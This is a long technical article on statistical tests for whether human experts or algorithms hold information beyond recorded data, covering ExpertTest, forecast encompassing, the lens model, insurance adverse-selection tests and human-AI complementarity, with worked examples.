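# Testing forecasters and algorithms for hidden information, and how the tests relate to building tools that complement human judgement

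## Forecasters, recorded data and hidden information

A forecaster may know things about a case that the recorded data do not show. Doctors talk to their patients and sports scouts watch players in person, while a predictive algorithm has only the entries in a file. Statisticians have devised tests to detect such extra knowledge from a forecaster's past predictions, and the same tests apply to algorithmic forecasters. Researchers in a neighbouring field build tools that combine human and algorithmic judgement. The two fields share much of their mathematics, and researchers have only partly worked out how closely the fields' problems are related.

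Suppose two patients come to an emergency department with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals commonly assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine items, including haemoglobin, blood pressure and pulse, and these two match on all nine. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) calls such patients "observationally indistinguishable", because an algorithm that uses only those items cannot tell them apart. A physician speaks to both, admits one and sends the other home. The physician may have learned that one of them takes blood thinners, which raise the risk of severe bleeding and are not part of the score, or may have been guessing. One pair cannot show which, but a few hundred pairs might. If the physician is using information that the score leaves out, the admitted patients will turn out to have needed hospital care more often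 than the patients sent home.

### Notation and conditional independence

X stands for the recorded features, which are the data about a case that are available to an algorithm or an auditor. In this case, they are the nine items. Y is the outcome, such as whether the patient needs urgent treatment, dies within 30 days or has to come back after discharge. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the forecast, or a decision that implies one, as admitting a patient implies a prediction of trouble. U is the hidden information, which is anything that bears on the outcome and reaches the forecaster but is absent from X, such as what the patient said about blood thinners.

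Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, tied the four together with two equations:

Y = f(X, U) + ε₁

Ŷ = f̂(X, U) + ε₂

The functions f and f̂ are unknown, and ε₁ and ε₂ are noise. An auditor sees X, Y and Ŷ for a batch of past cases, but not U. The forecast noise, ε₂, covers anything that influences the forecaster but has no bearing on the outcome. Alur and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Eren and Mocan, which found that judges gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team. The judge knows the football result and the case file omits it, but it is not hidden information in the sense used here because it has nothing to do with the juvenile.

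Suppose now that the physician has no hidden information. Then anyone who already knows a patient's recorded features learns nothing more about the outcome from hearing what the physician decided. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it

Y ⟂ Ŷ | X

which reads "Y is independent of Ŷ given X". In terms of probabilities, P(Y | X, Ŷ) = P(Y | X). To put invented numbers on it, say that 200 patients share one and the same record, that the physician admits half of them, and that 40 of the 200 come to harm. Under conditional independence, about 20 of those 40 will be among the admitted. If 32 of them are, the decisions carry something that the record lacks. (The reasoning assumes that admission does not itself change who comes to harm, which in a hospital is a large assumption.)

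The question would be trivial without the condition on X, because any competent forecaster's predictions are associated with outcomes when both depend on the recorded features. Holding X fixed removes the part of the association that comes from those features.

Conditioning on X also removes any credit for skill in interpreting X. A physician who draws conclusions from the nine items that no formula has matched will still read two identical records in the same way, so conditional independence holds and the test does not detect the skill. Alur (2023), in a plain-language summary of the paper, counts intuition and judgement among the things that a test might pick up, but this is right only for intuition that draws on something outside X. The result therefore depends on the choice of X. If an auditor uses the risk score's total as X instead of the nine items behind it, patients with equal totals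 can differ in their items, so a skilled reading of the items will show up as added information. The test then measures whether the physician adds anything to this particular score.

### Accuracy and added information

A simpler check would be to compare error rates and see who forecasts better. Alur and colleagues constructed an example in which that comparison misleads. The outcome is

Y = X + U + ε₁

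where X, U and the noise are independent of one another and average zero. An algorithm that sees only X does the best it can and forecasts X. The expert sees both X and U but handles them crudely, noting only whether each is positive or negative:

Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂

Here sign equals +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. Another expert might take no account of U at all:

Ŷ = sign(X) + ε₂

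The two experts, one informed and one uninformed, both leave much of the information in X unused. But the informed expert's forecasts contain a little information about U. An algorithm that uses only X can't recover that information, however much data it trains on, because U is independent of X.

In their simulations, Alur and colleagues drew X uniformly from −2 to 2 and U uniformly from −1 to 1, with standard normal noise. The algorithm's mean squared error was 1.33 and the informed expert's was 2.67. Some of that gap might reflect a bad choice of scale, so they also applied the best linear rescaling to the expert's forecasts. This reduced the expert's error to 1.92, which was still higher than the algorithm's. The remaining figures in the table follow from the same distributions by a short calculation.

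| Forecaster | Squared error | Error after the best linear rescaling | Algorithm's error after adding the best multiple of Ŷ − sign(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, forecasting X | 1.33 | 1.33 | – |
| Informed expert | 2.67 | 1.92 | 1.21 |
| Uninformed expert | 2.67 | 2.17 | 1.33 |

The two experts have exactly the same raw accuracy, but only the informed expert's forecast can improve the algorithm's. Subtracting sign(X), which the algorithm can compute itself, leaves sign(U) + ε₂ from the informed expert's forecast and only ε₂ from the uninformed expert's. Adding a quarter of this remainder to the algorithm's forecast, to give X + (Ŷ − sign(X))/4, cuts the error from 1.33 to 1.21 with the informed expert. With the uninformed expert it raises the error to 1.40, and the best weight on the remainder is zero. Even the informed expert's improvement is modest. A forecaster who knew X and U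 exactly would still have an error of 1, the variance of ε₁, so knowing U can reduce the error by at most 0.33. The informed expert's noisy forecast achieves three-eighths of that reduction.

An expert who beats an algorithm doesn't necessarily have hidden information either, because the algorithm may be a poor one. Beating the best possible forecast from X would prove that the expert has it, but nobody knows what that forecast is outside a constructed example. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, note that algorithms often forecast better than people, that people often have more information, and that the two are compatible. The 2023 paper reports evidence of both among emergency physicians.

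### Detecting, auditing and building

To detect hidden information in a forecaster, we use past cases to judge whether it is plausible that Y ⟂ Ŷ | X, meaning that the outcome Y is independent of the forecast Ŷ given the recorded data X. The method of Alur and colleagues swaps forecasts between closely matched cases and gives a p-value for this hypothesis, but it does not identify the hidden information U.

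An auditor can use the same set-up to test an algorithm, with the algorithm's output in place of Ŷ. X then holds the inputs that the operator has declared, and a failure of conditional independence suggests that the algorithm uses something else. Audits can have other aims, such as checking whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Auditors of algorithms, unlike auditors of physicians, can also submit cases of their own choosing and observe the outputs. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) proved a computational hardness result that they regard as the first scientific grounds for giving auditors this access rather than only a file of past predictions.

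Building a tool that complements a human takes more than detecting that the human has hidden information. In the example above, a test only has to detect that the expert's forecast varies with the part of Y that X leaves unexplained. The builder has to find the rule X + (Ŷ − sign(X))/4, or one about as good, from data, without knowing that the expert bases the forecast on signs. If a person will make the final decision, the builder must also account for how that person responds to the tool.

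Alur and colleagues call detecting hidden information the "upstream" problem and designing tools the "downstream" one, and their paper deals with detection. In the closing discussion, they say the two problems have a very similar structure and conjecture "a tight connection between these auditing and learning problems". By "auditing" they mean detecting hidden information in a human forecaster, and by "learning" they mean building a predictor or tool from data. They don't state the conjecture formally or prove it, and they leave the question for future work. As a precedent, they cite a 2018 paper in which Kearns and colleagues proved a connection of this sort for fairness across subgroups.

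The strength of the conjecture depends on what "tight" means. In a weak version, an expert's forecasts contain hidden information exactly when a better predictor exists. This is almost immediate for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, because if knowing Ŷ changes the probability of Y given X, a forecast that uses the changed probability has a lower error than any forecast from X alone. It can fail for outcomes on a continuous scale, where an expert may know which cases are volatile without knowing which way they will go, which doesn't improve a forecast of the average. In a stronger version, anyone with an efficient way of detecting hidden information would also have an efficient way of building a better predictor, and the reverse, with little extra data and computation. The stronger version would matter in practice, and Kearns and colleagues obtained a result of this kind for fairness.

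### Complementarity

A human and an algorithm achieve complementarity when the two together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the usual formal version, with L for the loss, or average error, over a set of cases:

L(team) < min{L(human), L(algorithm)}

This is a stricter standard than helping the human. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call it "human augmentation" when the team beats the unaided human, and "synergy" when it also beats the algorithm. But Ferrario and colleagues point out that two very poor forecasters can still meet the stricter standard by being slightly less poor together than either is alone.

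Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace complementarity to differences in information, where one party has data that the other lacks, and differences in capability, where the parties process the same data differently. They ran an experiment on each. In the experiment on information, 101 participants estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from a model that knew the address, the size and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half the participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not have. Working alone, these participants missed the price by $200,510 on average, compared with $163,080 for the model. When they could see the model's estimate, their average error fell to $148,009. Participants without the photograph had an average error of $160,095 with the model's help, which is not a statistically significant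 improvement on the model alone. The participants with photographs resemble the informed expert, who is less accurate than the algorithm but can still add to it.

In the experiment on capability, people and a model classified the same distorted pictures of everyday objects. People misclassified about 30% of them and the model 27%; together they misclassified 25%. When people were paired with a model that the researchers had trained to do well on the pictures people find hard, the joint error rate fell to 15%, although this model's own error rate was also 27%. So people can complement a particular algorithm even when they have no information it lacks, though a better model of the same pictures might have matched them.

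Hidden information is necessary for a more demanding kind of complementarity, which is a gain over every algorithm that one could train on X. If Y ⟂ Ŷ | X, no combination of X and Ŷ can improve on the best forecast from X alone. In this sense, Alur and colleagues describe their test as assessing a necessary condition.

It guarantees nothing, though, and there is some disagreement about why. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) model a person who has one signal about the truth and receives another from an AI. If the person knows exactly how both signals relate to the truth, any AI signal that is not redundant can lower the squared error. Usually the person does not know how good the AI is. In that case, a rule can still guarantee an improvement if the AI's signal has at least some known minimum correlation with the truth and its errors are not positively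 correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed improvement requires a correspondingly better AI or a less accurate person. Byun and Wilder found such a positive correlation between the errors of people and large language models on forecasting and social-science benchmarks.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead argues that failures in practice must come from people using the AI's signal badly, because a decision-maker who integrates it optimally can never do worse for having seen it. But optimal integration requires knowing how good the signal is and how much it overlaps with one's own, and Byun and Wilder's decision-maker lacks part of that knowledge.

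Someone also has to recognise the cases in which the human is right and the algorithm wrong. Campagner and colleagues discuss these cases, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases. Such cases can exist without producing any synergy, which depends on whether one party can identify and correct the other's errors case by case. Their paper cites a theorem by Peng and colleagues that a rule based only on the two parties' overall accuracy cannot, in general, achieve synergy.

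Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants got explanations of the AI's output but no such feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When they got both, the combination tended to do better, though the interval around that estimate includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so the pattern may have other causes. One possible explanation is that people have to see outcomes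 before they can tell when their own information is more useful than the algorithm's.

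## Earlier tests for private information in forecasts and judgements

Economists and psychologists had ways of measuring a forecaster's extra knowledge long before anyone compared physicians with machine-learning models. Most of these methods rely on correlations and linear regressions. In linear methods, the calculation that detects added information also gives the weight to put on it, so testing for the information and building a tool that uses it are the same task.

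### The best weight on a second forecast

Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, choosing the weights from each set's past errors. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

To see why, let F₁ and F₂ be two forecasts of the outcome Y, each correct on average, with errors e₁ = Y − F₁ and e₂ = Y − F₂. The errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂. If we put weight λ on the second forecast and 1 − λ on the first, the combined forecast has the error (1 − λ)e₁ + λe₂, whose variance is

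V(λ) = (1 − λ)²σ₁² + λ²σ₂² + 2λ(1 − λ)σ₁₂

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

λ = (σ₁² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

Suppose that the first forecaster's errors have variance 4, the second's have variance 9, and the covariance is 1. Then λ = 3/11, or about 0.27, and the combined error variance is about 3.18. The second forecaster is much less accurate, but combining the two forecasts still reduces the better one's error variance by about a fifth. If the covariance is 4, however, λ = 0 and the second forecast adds nothing, even though its accuracy has not changed. Above 4, λ is negative, so the second forecast helps again, but by moving the combined forecast away from it.

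The denominator in the formula is the variance of F₂ − F₁, the gap between the two forecasts. With the best weight, the error variance falls by λ² times that quantity. There is therefore a gain exactly when λ differs from zero, and testing whether λ is zero is testing whether the second forecast adds anything. An ordinary regression does both jobs:

Y − F₁ = λ(F₂ − F₁) + error

The test regresses the first forecaster's error on the gap between the forecasts. The estimated slope is the combination weight, and its t-statistic is the test statistic.

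Economists say that one forecast "encompasses" another when the best combination of the two gives the second no weight. Chong and Hendry brought the term to forecasting in 1986. *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998) showed that the regression test is unreliable when the forecast errors are not normally distributed. If the errors have heavy tails, large errors and large gaps between the forecasts tend to occur together, and the usual formula then understates the uncertainty in the slope. *Tests for multiple forecast encompassing* (Harvey and Newbold, 2000) extended the idea to several rival forecasts at once, and *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) adapted it to probability forecasts.

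Alur and colleagues simulated two experts with the same raw accuracy, only one of whom had hidden information. The formula distinguishes them: if F₁ is the algorithm's forecast, X, the best weight is 3/14 on the informed expert and zero on the uninformed one. The weighted average with the informed expert has an error of 1.23, slightly above the 1.21 that was possible after subtracting sign(X) from the expert's forecast.

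This works because X is the best forecast possible from the recorded data. If the algorithm were badly fitted and forecast X/2 instead, the uninformed expert would get a positive weight despite knowing nothing beyond the recorded data. With X drawn uniformly from −2 to 2, as in the simulations, the gap between the two forecasts would have a variance of 4/3 and a covariance of 1/6 with the algorithm's error, so the weight would be 1/8. A positive λ therefore shows that the second forecaster adds something to the first forecast, but this may be either hidden information or just a better use of X.

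### The Federal Reserve and commercial forecasters

The same ambiguity affects a well-known result about central banks. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, tested whether the US Federal Reserve knew more about future inflation than commercial forecasters did. The bank's staff prepare a forecast before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. The bank releases this forecast only after five years, so commercial forecasters could not have copied it.

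The 1996 working-paper version, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, takes commercial forecasts from two surveys of professional forecasters and from one firm, Data Resources, Inc. Romer and Romer used the encompassing regression above, regressing the commercial forecasters' errors on the gap between the Federal Reserve's forecast and the commercial one. For horizons beyond the current quarter, the slopes were typically between 1 and 1.5 and almost always significant at the 99% level. A slope of 1 means someone with both forecasts should discard the commercial one.

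Romer and Romer checked their result in several ways. They used the Federal Reserve's forecast from the month before, to put it at a disadvantage. They dropped the years from late 1979 to 1984, when inflation fell sharply, as the Federal Reserve had predicted. They also controlled for the information in the other commercial forecasts. The slope stayed close to 1 at most horizons.

But they doubt that the bank had secret data. It sees official statistics at most a few days early, which could hardly help it forecast inflation several quarters ahead. Inside knowledge of its own interest-rate plans is also an unlikely explanation, because monetary policy takes at least three or four quarters to affect inflation and the advantage appears sooner. They think the most likely explanation is that the staff process information better, since the Federal Reserve spends far more on forecasting than any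 commercial firm.

The regression detects better processing of published data as well as hidden information, because it holds fixed only the commercial forecast, which, like a risk score's total, is an imperfect summary of the record. Output in the current quarter may be an exception, because the Federal Reserve compiles the index of industrial production itself and may have had more data.

D'Agostino and Whelan, in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, found that between 1992 and 2001 the Federal Reserve kept this advantage only for inflation forecasts over very short horizons.

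### The lens model

Psychologists studying human judgement controlled for the recorded data themselves, rather than for another person's forecast. Their framework is the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. A judge cannot observe the outcome directly and must infer it from "cues", which serve as the lens. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early application from 1955, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

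A correlation of 0.47 could reflect good use of the four features or knowledge of something else about the patients. An equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 separates the two. It starts from two linear regressions on the same cues X, one predicting the outcome Y and the other predicting the judgement Ŷ. Then

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

where

- rₐ, called achievement, is the correlation between judgement and outcome;
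- Rₑ is the multiple correlation between the cues and the outcome, or how predictable the outcome is from the cues;
- Rₛ is the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgement, or how consistently the judge follows a linear rule;
- G, called matching, is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, and it is high when the judge weights the cues as the best linear rule would;
- C is the correlation between the two regressions' residuals.

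The equation follows from scaling Y and Ŷ to have variance 1 and splitting each into the part that its regression predicts and a residual. The predicted parts have standard deviations Rₑ and Rₛ and correlation G, which gives the first term. The residuals have standard deviations √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²) and correlation C, which gives the second. There are no cross terms because regression residuals are uncorrelated with the cues.

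The residual of Y is the part of the outcome that a linear rule cannot predict from the cues. The residual of Ŷ is the part of the judgement that the cues do not explain. If the judge has no hidden information and follows a linear rule, this second residual is only noise. If the two residuals are correlated, the judge seems to be responding to something that is relevant to the outcome but missing from the record. C is the correlation between the residuals, which statisticians call a partial correlation, and it is a linear measure of departure from conditional independence. Skill in weighting the cues raises G but does not change C.

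C also measures how much a tool builder could gain by using the judgement. Adding the judgement to the regression of the outcome on the cues reduces the unexplained variance by the fraction C². In the simulations of Alur and colleagues, C is 0.29 for the informed expert, which gives a reduction of about 8%, and both are zero for the uninformed expert.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens-model statistics for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. The average C was 0.05 and the median was zero. The average was higher among experts and in tasks where judges had to find or assess the cues for themselves:

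| Tasks | Number of tasks | Mean achievement, rₐ | Mean C | Gain in achievement from replacing the judge with a linear model of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice judges | 200 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Expert judges | 27 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Cues given to the judge | 211 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Cues the judge had to find or assess | 40 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Laboratory studies | 208 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
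| Field studies | 48 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The low overall average is poor evidence that judges lack hidden information. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises in which the experimenter supplied every cue and there was little else to know. Many experimental papers did not report C, so Karelaia and Hogarth entered it as zero, which they consider reasonable given how the experimenters generated the data. The figure of 0.17 for experts is more relevant to physicians or managers, although it comes from only 27 tasks. At the experts' average values, the second term of the equation contributes about 0.06 to an achievement of 0.49. The gap between field and laboratory studies was not statistically significant.

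The last column of the table concerns bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling method of that name), which replaces a judge with a linear model of the judge's past judgements. The model applies the judge's cue weights consistently, so it removes the judge's inconsistency along with any hidden information. On average the model forecasts better than the judge. For experts the two effects almost cancel, as one would expect if experts' residuals contain more than noise.

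*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average C of 0.08 from earlier work and omits C from its own analysis because it is so small. This is sensible for explaining accuracy, but C is the only part of the equation that measures added information. C can also be small even when a judge is well informed, because noise in the judgements inflates the residual and pulls the correlation towards zero.

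### Managers' intuition

Blattberg and Hoch brought the residual into business forecasting, where companies often have both a statistical model and a manager with opinions. One way of isolating the manager's contribution is to regress the manager's forecast on the model's. In the notation of *Improving judgmental adjustment of model-based forecasts*,

EF = α + β MF + I

where EF is the manager's forecast, MF is the model's, and the residual I is "intuition". If I is correlated with the part of the outcome that the model misses, the manager adds something to the model.

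Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, found that a combination of model and manager did better than either alone in all five business forecasting situations they studied. On average, the combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, a 16% improvement. They also examined a rule of thumb that weights model and manager equally.

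An equal split beats both forecasters when the best weight on the manager is between 1/4 and 3/4, because V(λ) is a parabola with its lowest point at the best weight. In the first numerical example above, the best weight was 3/11, just inside that range, and equal weights give an error variance of 3.75, compared with 4 for the better forecaster alone. The informed expert's best weight, 3/14, is just outside it, and averaging that expert equally with the algorithm raises the error variance from 1.33 to 1.42. So an expert can have hidden information even when a simple average does worse than the algorithm alone. Forecasters often use equal weights anyway, because weights estimated from a short record can be far from the best ones.

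Averaging a model's forecast with an expert's can improve accuracy even when the expert has no hidden information. Franses (2011), in *Averaging model forecasts and expert forecasts*, splits an expert's forecast into an implicit model, which an analyst could reconstruct from data, and unobserved intuition. When the implicit model dominates, it can explain the gain from averaging, and Franses found support for this explanation in 1,221 cases. In such cases the expert is in effect a second model, and the company could have gained the same benefit by improving its first one.

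Managers often adjust a model's forecast themselves instead of making a separate forecast for someone else to combine with it. Van Dijk and Franses (2019) report that the adjusted forecasts are often no better than the originals. A manager who adjusts a forecast has to choose how much weight to give their own judgement, without necessarily knowing the errors and covariance that determine the best weight.

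### Insurance buyers

Insurance customers may know more about their own risks than the insurer does. Someone who expects to have accidents has a reason to buy more cover, so the choice of cover is an implied forecast. In the notation of the previous section, X is what the insurer has on file, Ŷ is the level of cover and Y is whether the customer later has an accident. If customers act on hidden information, those with more cover should have more accidents than others with the same information on file.

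Chiappori and Salanié published an influential version of this test in 2000, using the contracts of recently licensed French motorists. From the insurer's variables, they fitted one model to predict who bought more than the legal minimum of cover and another to predict who had an accident, then tested whether the two models' residuals were correlated. This is close to testing whether C is zero, adapted to yes-or-no variables. They also sorted the drivers into cells with the same recorded characteristics and tested whether cover and accidents were independent within each cell, which avoids assuming a particular formula for the effect of X. Neither method gave evidence of hidden information.

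In 1994, Puelz and Snow found evidence of hidden information in car insurance. Dionne, Gouriéroux and Vanasse argued in 2001 that this finding probably came from an incomplete statistical model. Using similar data from a Canadian insurer, they allowed for non-linear effects of the recorded variables and found no sign of hidden information.

Later results are mixed. In *Asymmetric information in insurance* (2006), Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues showed that theory predicts a positive correlation under much more general conditions than earlier models assumed, and they found one in French data. Cohen and Siegelman reviewed the literature in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* and found the correlation in some markets and groups of policies but not in others.

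A test for correlation between insurance cover and losses can't settle whether buyers had hidden information. People with generous cover may take less care, which produces a positive correlation even if they knew nothing special when they bought it. Cautious people may buy more insurance and also have fewer losses, which can cancel the effect of hidden information. In *A Simple Test of Private Information in the Insurance Markets*, Gan, Huang and Mayer proposed a test that allows for such differences in attitudes to risk and applied it to long-term care insurance. Finkelstein and McGarry had found in 2006 that people's own expectations of entering a nursing home predicted whether they did so, even after accounting for what insurers knew. Yet people with long-term care insurance were no more likely to enter one than people without it.

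### What linear tests miss

As the dispute over car insurance shows, linear methods can mistake skill for hidden information. Suppose that a patient's risk rises when body temperature is either too high or too low, and that a physician who knows only the temperature judges the risk well. If high and low readings are equally common, a straight line fitted to temperature predicts neither the risk nor the physician's judgement. The residuals then contain all the variation in both, and C equals the physician's full accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that C picks up non-linear use of the cues as well as missing cues, so even the experts' 0.17 does not measure hidden information alone. Swapping forecasts between patients with identical temperatures, as Alur and colleagues do, would avoid this mistake.

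Linear tests can also miss hidden information altogether. Suppose that X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, that U is independent of X and averages zero, and that

Y = XU and Ŷ = U

When X is +1, the forecast Ŷ is exactly right. When X is −1, it has the right size but the wrong sign, so anyone who knows X can correct it perfectly. Across all cases, however, the correlation between forecast and outcome is zero, and so is C. The best forecast from X alone is zero in every case, and when that is the first forecast, the best weight on Ŷ is also zero. The regression therefore does not detect the information in Ŷ, even though combining Ŷ with X would remove all the error.

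This happens because the same weight is used for all cases. The best weight is +1 in one group and −1 in the other. With only two groups, it is easy to calculate a weight for each, but patients can be grouped by their hospital records in more ways than there are patients. The modern version of the calculation uses groups within which no available model can predict who will do better or worse.

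## A test that swaps forecasts between matched cases

To avoid mistaking skill for hidden information, as linear tests can, Alur and colleagues compare cases whose records are the same, or nearly the same. Their test, ExpertTest, works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of the distance between two records, such as the straight-line distance after scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1.
2. Find the two cases with the closest records and set them aside as a pair. Repeat with the remaining cases until there are L pairs.
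3. Compute the forecaster's total error on the paired cases, for example the sum of squared errors.
4. Toss a fair coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the pair's two forecasts, leaving the records and outcomes where they are. Compute the total error again. Repeat this step K times, starting from the real data each time.
5. Count how often the shuffled data have a smaller error than the real data, settling ties by a coin toss. This share, τ, is the p-value.

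A small τ means the forecaster would rarely have done so well if the forecasts had been assigned at random within each pair. If τ is 0.05 or less, an auditor testing at the 5% level concludes that the forecaster has hidden information.

### Exchangeability

Suppose two patients have the same record. The physician admitted the first, who came to harm, and sent home the second, who did not. If the physician has no hidden information, the chance of admission depends only on the record, so it is the same number q for both patients. The probability of admitting only the first is q(1 − q), and the probability of admitting only the second is (1 − q)q. These are equal whatever q is. So given that the physician admitted exactly one of them, each was equally likely to be the one admitted, even once we know the outcomes.

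Random quantities are exchangeable if every reordering of them is equally probable. Without hidden information, the real dataset and its K shuffled versions are exchangeable, so the real one is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places when we rank them by error. It therefore ranks among the best 5% about 5% of the time.

Because q cancels, the auditor doesn't need to know it, or anything else about how the physician reasons. This is the main difference between ExpertTest and two methods that inspired it, the "knockoffs" of Candès and colleagues and the conditional permutation test of Berrett and colleagues. Those methods use the distribution of forecasts for each record, so applying them to a physician would require a statistical model of the physician's decisions.

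### An example with six pairs

With yes-or-no forecasts and outcomes, we can work out the p-value by hand, and most pairs don't affect it. If the physician admitted both patients, or neither, a swap changes nothing. If the decisions differed but both patients came to harm, or neither did, a swap moves a mistake from one patient to the other without changing the number of mistakes. A swap matters only when the two patients differ in both decision and outcome. It then adds two mistakes if the physician admitted the patient who came to harm, and removes two if the physician admitted the other.

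Every swap that changes the number of errors therefore either adds one wrongful admission and one wrongful discharge or removes one of each. So the p-value is the same whether we consider a wrongful discharge just as bad as a wrongful admission or a hundred times worse.

Suppose that there are five pairs in which a swap raises the error and one in which it lowers it, as among the 100 closest pairs in the hospital data of Alur and colleagues. Six coin tosses have 64 equally likely results:

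| Swaps among the five pairs | Sixth pair | Number of results | Mistakes compared with the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Swapped | 1 | Two fewer |
| None | Not swapped | 1 | The same |
| One | Swapped | 5 | The same |
| All other combinations | – | 57 | More |

One of the 64 results is better than the result from the real data, and six tie with it. Counting each tie as half gives (1 + 3)/64 = 0.0625. Alur and colleagues got 0.061 using 1,000 random shuffles.

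Counting ties as half slightly favours the forecaster. Without hidden information, each of the six pairs is equally likely to be of either kind, so the chance that at least five of them favour the physician is 7/64, or about 0.11. The proof that the test is valid requires the auditor to put tied datasets in a single random order, but the procedure tosses a separate coin for each tie, which over many shuffles amounts to counting half of them. This can produce more false alarms than the stated level allows when there are few relevant pairs, though the difference is small when there are dozens.

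The other 94 pairs contribute nothing, so the number of relevant pairs is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than L. If there were four relevant pairs and the physician was right in all of them, the p-value would still be 1/16 with ties counted in full.

### The choice of error measure

The test is valid for any error measure, but its ability to detect hidden information depends on which one the auditor chooses. With squared error, swapping the forecasts in a pair changes the total by

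2(y₁ − y₂)(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two outcomes and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ the two forecasts. This is positive when the case with the higher forecast also had the higher outcome. The test therefore measures whether forecasts and outcomes rise together among cases with the same record. In statistical terms, it tests whether the covariance of Y and Ŷ given X is positive on average.

This gives a direct link to building a better predictor. Call the average covariance c, and let v be the average variance of the forecasts among cases with the same record. Take the best forecast from X and add

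(c/v) × (Ŷ − the forecaster's average forecast for that record)

This lowers the mean squared error by c²/v. For the informed expert in the first section, c is 1/2 and v is 2, which gives the weight of 1/4 used there. So whenever c is positive, a better predictor exists and we know its form. But using it requires estimating both the best forecast from X and the forecaster's average forecast for each record. ExpertTest needs neither estimate, so detecting hidden information is easier than building a predictor that uses it.

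The test can also miss hidden information when it scores forecasts by squared error. In the previous section's example, where Y = XU and Ŷ = U, swaps raise the error among cases with X = +1 and lower it by as much among cases with X = −1, so the test rejects no more often than it would by chance. An auditor who suspected the reversal could detect the information by scoring X × Ŷ instead of Ŷ, but would need to know where the sign changes.

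When the direction is consistent, the test can work well even if the forecaster is inaccurate. Alur and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with the informed expert, using 100 pairs and 100 shuffles. At the 5% level, the test detected the hidden information in 94% of simulations. When they added U to the record, so that nothing was hidden, the test gave a false positive in 3%.

### Imperfect matches

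Exact matches become scarce as the number of features grows, and there may be none when the features are finely measured. Suppose a physician admits 50% of patients with one record and 51% of patients with a slightly different one. We pair one patient of each kind and learn that the physician admitted exactly one of them. The probability that the physician admitted the first patient is then 49%, so the 50% probability given by a fair coin is off by 0.01.

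Alur and colleagues use ε for the largest such discrepancy among the L pairs. For a pair with records x and x′ and forecasts ŷ and ŷ′, let Q(ŷ | x) be the probability, or density, of forecast ŷ given record x. The odds of the real arrangement against the swapped one are

r = Q(ŷ | x) Q(ŷ′ | x′) / [Q(ŷ′ | x) Q(ŷ | x′)]

and ε is the largest value of |1/(1 + r) − 1/2|. If the two records are identical, r = 1 and the discrepancy is zero. When the forecaster has no hidden information, the probability of a false alarm at level α has the bound

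P(τ ≤ α) ≤ α + (1 − (1 − ε)^L) + 1/(K + 1)

The last term comes from using a finite number of shuffles and is about 0.001 when K is 1,000. The middle term comes from imperfect matching. The test uses L fair coin tosses where it should use L slightly biased ones, and the two sets of tosses can be made to agree throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)^L.

Small discrepancies add up over many pairs. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.001, the middle term is about 0.095, so a test at the 5% level could have a false-alarm rate of up to 14.6%. With ε = 0.01, as in the example of 50% and 51%, the middle term is 0.63 and the guarantee is nearly useless. These are upper limits and the real rate may be much lower, but the auditor can't calculate ε without knowing how the forecaster responds to each record.

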